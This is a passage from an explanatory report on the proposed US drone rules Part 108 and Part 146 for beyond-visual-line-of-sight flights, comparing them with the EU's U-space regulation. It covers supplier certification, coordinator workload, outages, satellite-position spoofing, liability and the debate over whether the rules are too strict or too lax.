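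An operator that needs the service could supply its own. DRONELIFE noted that the FAA would not require any particular supplier, and FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that an operator supplying itself would have to show that it complies with Part 146. The operator would still have to share its plans, because the FAA would authorise only services that exchange data with others.

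Pilot Institute describes the proposed conformance monitoring as real-time, but the first version of the North Texas service offered only aggregate monitoring. A supplier that qualified for North Texas might therefore have to add real-time monitoring before it could support every flight under Part 108.

### What a supplier would have to prove

Part 146 would separate approval of the company from approval of its services. To get a certificate, a company would send the FAA its ownership details and its procedures for training, reporting, quality management and changes to its systems. It would then apply for an authorisation for each service, such as conflict detection.

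For each service, according to the FAA's privacy assessment, the supplier would have to:

- state the minimum performance the service needs and prove that it can deliver it
- show that the service follows a published industry standard
- show that its data exchange is secure, and that its software updates follow FAA requirements
- show that the service helps aircraft operators comply with aviation rules

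The data exchange must also include authentication, which confirms who sent a message, and non-repudiation, which prevents the sender from later denying having sent it. After a collision, investigators could then establish whether a supplier sent a warning, instead of choosing between two companies' accounts.

The proposal also sorts suppliers into three levels. Pilot Institute explains that Level 1 services support Part 108 flights without giving the operator relief from any rule, Level 2 services support flights that depend on such relief, and Level 3 services support flights outside Part 108. SkyGrid, which develops these services, argues in *Part 146 ADSP Certification* that the levels should reflect more closely how critical each service is. AUVSI similarly objects that whether Part 146 covers a service depends more on system architecture than on what the data is for. Both objections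 seem reasonable, because a program that misses an overlap between two flight plans is dangerous whether or not the operator is relying on it for relief from a rule.

### The American timetable

Congress ordered the BVLOS rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which gave the FAA four months to propose the rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The agency missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). That made the final rule due by 7 December 2026.

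President Trump's June 2025 executive order set a goal of 240 days for the final rule. Lawyers disagreed about when the count began, but the FAA missed both of the dates they calculated. Crowell & Moring counted from the order and put the deadline at 1 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) counted from the proposal and put it at 2 April.

The final rule reached the White House on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan, so suppliers still need letters of acceptance.

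Even if the FAA issued the rule promptly, no one would be certified immediately, because the agency would have to build an online system for applications from manufacturers, operators and suppliers. The FAA would also depend on industry standards, and AUVSI says the agency's participation in writing them has varied. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for commercial growth.

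### How Europe approves flights and suppliers

The European Union has had binding rules for longer. Its U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664, has applied since January 2023, but it covers only airspace that a member state has designated as U-space after assessing the risks. A city's drone operators may therefore wait years for the services if their government does not act.

In designated airspace, operators must use four services:

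- Network identification shares a drone's identity and position during the flight.
- Geo-awareness provides the airspace's limits and temporary restrictions.
- Flight authorisation approves each flight before it begins.
- Traffic information tells the operator about other aircraft nearby.

A member state can also require weather information and conformance monitoring. If it doesn't require conformance monitoring, a European drone may need permission for every flight, but no one has to check continuously that it follows the approved plan. Network identification would still show the drone's reported position.

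Under the regulation, drone B's operator in the earlier example of two crossing deliveries sends its supplier a request, and the supplier compares it with the flights already authorised. Because B's volume overlaps drone A's in space and time, the supplier rejects the request, but it may propose another time or route. If the operator accepts a later departure, the supplier issues an authorisation that sets how far the drone may deviate from its plan. When the drone is ready to leave, the operator must ask the supplier to activate the authorisation and wait for confirmation before starting.

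The supplier must also keep checking the authorisation after issuing it. If air traffic controllers report a crewed aircraft in an emergency, or the authorities close part of the route, the supplier may have to change or withdraw the authorisation.

National aviation authorities certify suppliers based in their own countries, and EASA certifies those based outside the EU. A supplier must show that its service is safe, secure and continuous. It must also have enough capital for its costs and risks, a business plan covering at least 12 months, and arrangements to cover its liabilities. It must keep operational records for at least 30 days, or longer if investigators need them. An operator can supply its own services, but the regulation then treats it as a supplier.

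| | Proposed American rules | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator needs the planning service | When enough people are near the route | When the flight is in designated U-space airspace |
| Live conformance monitoring | For several categories of operations | Only where the member state requires it |
| Can an operator supply itself? | Yes, under Part 146 | Yes, with a supplier's certificate |
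| Who certifies suppliers | FAA | National authority or EASA |
| Status in early December 2026 | Final rule under review | In force since January 2023 |

The American trigger depends on how many people are on the ground, while the European one depends on whether a government has designated the airspace. A farm drone that strays near a village could cross an American threshold while still over open countryside. In Europe, two delivery companies could fly over a busy town without exchanging plans if no government has designated the airspace. The American approach suits a country where companies open new delivery areas quickly, because it does not need a separate designation for each town. The European approach makes it easier to know which drones are taking part, and the benefit of planning depends heavily on knowing this.

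### From pilot to supervisor

Under Part 107, a remote pilot in command is responsible for each flight. Part 108 would move most of that responsibility to the company operating the drones. Its operations supervisor would answer for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither role would require a pilot certificate.

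The company would decide whether its supervisor was qualified by training, experience or expertise. Flight coordinators would need at least five hours' supervised experience with the make and model of drone, according to Pilot Institute. They could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

It is less clear what a coordinator could do if the software made a mistake. The FAA says coordinators would intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) says that if the automation failed, the person overseeing it would have "very little control over the aircraft". These descriptions may be compatible. Pilot Institute explains that the proposal relies on "simplified user interaction", in which the drone keeps itself stable without human input. A coordinator could then probably tell the drone to wait, land or return, but not steer it by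 hand.

Those commands would be enough for many faults. If a drone's parcel winch jams, the coordinator can send it home. The commands are less useful when a drone is seconds from hitting something, as in the earlier head-on example.

### How many drones can one person watch?

The FAA says it would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once. According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators in their manuals. AUVSI thought the limits on drones per supervisor could be confusing. Permits also limit a company's fleet, for example to 100 drones for package delivery, but one person could not necessarily watch all 100.

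The FAA's field test offers some evidence about workload. Suppose that each drone needs attention once an hour, at random times, for the 74 seconds that replanning took on average in New York, and that a coordinator deals with one drone at a time. With N drones, the share of the hour the coordinator spends on them is

b = N × 74/3,600

This is also roughly the chance that a new alert arrives while the coordinator is busy. If every alert takes exactly 74 seconds, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before the coordinator can begin on one:

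average wait = 74 × b/[2(1 − b)] seconds

| Drones per coordinator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 21% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 41% | 26 seconds |
| 40 | 82% | 171 seconds |

Doubling the number of drones from 20 to 40 makes the average wait more than six times as long. The real limit depends on how often drones need help, which we cannot estimate from the field test because its organisers created many of the problems. Better software would also shorten each intervention.

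Alerts with a common cause tend to arrive together. If a closed road junction or a sudden storm affects all 20 drones, the coordinator takes more than 23 minutes to reach the last one, while the 3-kilometre delivery in the earlier example takes less than four. A company that relies on its coordinator to reroute drones one by one would therefore need many more people than it needs on an ordinary day. Otherwise, the drones need an automatic response that is safe even when they all use it at once.

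Before approving a ratio of drones to coordinators, a regulator could cut the data link to a whole simulated fleet and measure how long the coordinator takes to make every drone safe. The average workload on a quiet afternoon is a poor predictor of that time.

### When a supplier fails during a flight

Suppose drone A is in its third volume at 10:01:30 when its supplier's servers fail. A's plan may still be in the shared index, and drone B's supplier already has a copy. As long as A keeps to its plan, B's plan still avoids A.

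It is often safer for A's operator to finish the planned flight than to order the drone back at once, because the return route may cross airspace that other companies have reserved. But the supplier can no longer warn B's operator if A strays, so the longer A flies, the more its operator depends on A's own avoidance system.

An outage at one supplier can stop new flights by other suppliers' customers as well as its own, as happened in North Texas.

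The proposed American rules would give each party different duties after the outage:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Operator | Report the failed data service to the FAA and keep records of each flight, including its path |
| Supplier | Follow its reporting and quality procedures, and keep records of tests and software revisions |
| FAA | Oversee the supplier and decide whether it may continue |

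The certificate would give the FAA more power over the supplier than a letter does. FLYING reports that Part 146 would class suppliers as air agencies, like flight schools, and American law already lets the FAA suspend or revoke an air agency's certificate. But the FAA would find it hard to suspend a dominant supplier, because that would ground all the supplier's customers. The threat of suspension would be more believable if there were several suppliers and operators could switch between them quickly.

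Operators have ten days to report most reportable events and 96 hours to report security occurrences, according to Pilot Institute. Ten days is enough time to investigate an ordinary breakdown, but far too long to wait when other operators may share a software error. At the monthly rate Negron gave for overlapping flights, about 33,000 more such flights would take off before the report was due. Suppliers therefore need to warn each other within minutes or hours, even if the full report comes later.

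### When a drone reports the wrong position

An outage is easier to notice than a false satellite signal. If somebody transmits a signal that makes drone A calculate that it is 100 metres north of its true position, the autopilot turns south to correct the apparent error. The drone is then 100 metres south of its route, which is 70 metres outside its corridor, but it reports that it is in the middle.

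The supplier compares the false position with the volume and finds nothing wrong, so conformance monitoring does not detect the error and the coordinator sees drone A on course. Authentication does not help either, because the message did come from drone A. The drone's Remote ID broadcast would probably repeat the error, since it normally uses satellite positions too.

Finding the error requires a source of position that does not depend on the same signal. The drone could compare the ground below with a stored map or check its movement with inertial sensors, or a ground station could track it by radar. The ground station would work even if the drone's own software were at fault.

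The proposal would spread responsibility for preventing such attacks. According to the FAA's fact sheet, manufacturers would have to protect drones from intentional electronic interference, while operators would need policies to protect their facilities, networks and data. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* explains that suppliers would also have to protect their networks and data. Companies reporting cybersecurity incidents would have to identify any weakness that led to loss of control or unauthorised access, and explain what they did about it.

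These duties leave a gap because operators cannot report attacks they do not notice. The FAA's list of reportable events includes security breaches that cause loss of control, and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area. If a drone flies 100 metres off course and then delivers its parcel normally, its operator may think neither has happened. The operator's records and its supplier's would therefore not show how common such attacks are.

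### Who pays for the damage?

Approving a supplier does not determine who must compensate a person hit by a falling drone. US courts would generally have to decide that from state law and the contracts between the companies.

If a supplier miscalculated an overlap and two drones collided, an injured person could argue that the operators were responsible for their flights. The operators could argue that they relied on a service the FAA had authorised. The supplier might reply that an operator had sent it a bad route or that a drone had left its volume. The records required by the proposal would help a court choose between these accounts, but they would not ensure that the losing company could pay.

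European suppliers must have arrangements to cover their liabilities, in proportion to the damage they might cause. The FAA's list of documents that a supplier would have to submit includes no such arrangement. A small supplier that failed badly could therefore be legally responsible for the damage but unable to pay for it.

An operator that supplies its own services avoids some of these arguments, but it also loses an outsider who might have noticed a mistake. Most of the conflicts that suppliers missed in NASA's demonstration were between their own customers, so tests of such an operator should include many conflicts within its own fleet, as well as conflicts with other companies' drones.

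### Is certification too light?

Critics who think the proposal too light can point to how much it relies on companies to vouch for themselves. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards, and operators would judge their own supervisors. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, written for companies that run power lines and pipelines, warns about this reliance on declarations. Pilots' groups also object that drones would lack good enough equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft, according to FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*.

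The permit, the lighter of the two approvals for operators, would cover some substantial businesses. According to Pilot Institute's summary, a delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) over Category 3 areas. Only applicants for the stricter operating certificate would have to submit a training programme, a ground risk assessment and a safety management system, according to the FAA's privacy assessment. A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards and checking that its remedies work. A company flying 100 drones over a suburb should probably need one too.

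Part 146 would be stricter for suppliers than current practice, in which a test-harness report can replace detailed results. Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* quotes Ganjoo of ANRA as saying that Part 146 would establish "certification and accountability" for these companies. As an established supplier, ANRA would benefit from a clear route to approval and might afford the cost more easily than a newcomer.

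A test harness is still a good way to find simple mistakes, because it can run every supplier's system through the same awkward cases. But it cannot show how often those cases arise, or what happens when several systems fail together. Publishing the detailed results would let rival suppliers and outside researchers look for cases the tests missed.

### Or too heavy?

Small operators make the opposite complaint. AUVSI warns that small companies and public safety agencies may struggle to meet some requirements, even under a permit. It also says the proposal does not explain how operators with waivers would move to the new system. Pilot Institute says operators would have to apply for new permits at least 120 days in advance, a long wait for a two-person inspection firm that has just won a contract.

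Smith reports in *FAA Part 146* that some participants at an industry meeting feared higher costs and dependence on a few large suppliers. Public safety officials worried about planning rules that do not suit emergencies, although Smith says suppliers have already shown they can give urgent flights automatic priority. Others thought the FAA might be privatising part of air traffic control. Experts at the meeting answered that suppliers would provide data but not control flights.

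Strict monitoring could also make planning less efficient. Smith reports a concern that if suppliers flag every small deviation, operators will reserve more airspace than they need so that they can avoid the alerts. In the crossing example, doubling each volume's time margins from 15 to 30 seconds would increase drone B's minimum delay from 80 to 110 seconds. The FAA could avoid most of this inefficiency by ignoring brief, harmless deviations when it reviews an operator's record, while still requiring immediate warnings when a drone approaches another operator's volume.

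The two sets of complaints are mostly about different organizations. A police department with three drones can do only limited harm through poor paperwork, whereas a supplier with a faulty overlap check can put thousands of flights at risk in a week. AUVSI plans to propose simpler ways for low-risk operators to comply, particularly in rural areas. The FAA could accept that proposal and still demand more evidence from large suppliers, including a test of what happens to every drone in the air when a supplier's service stops.
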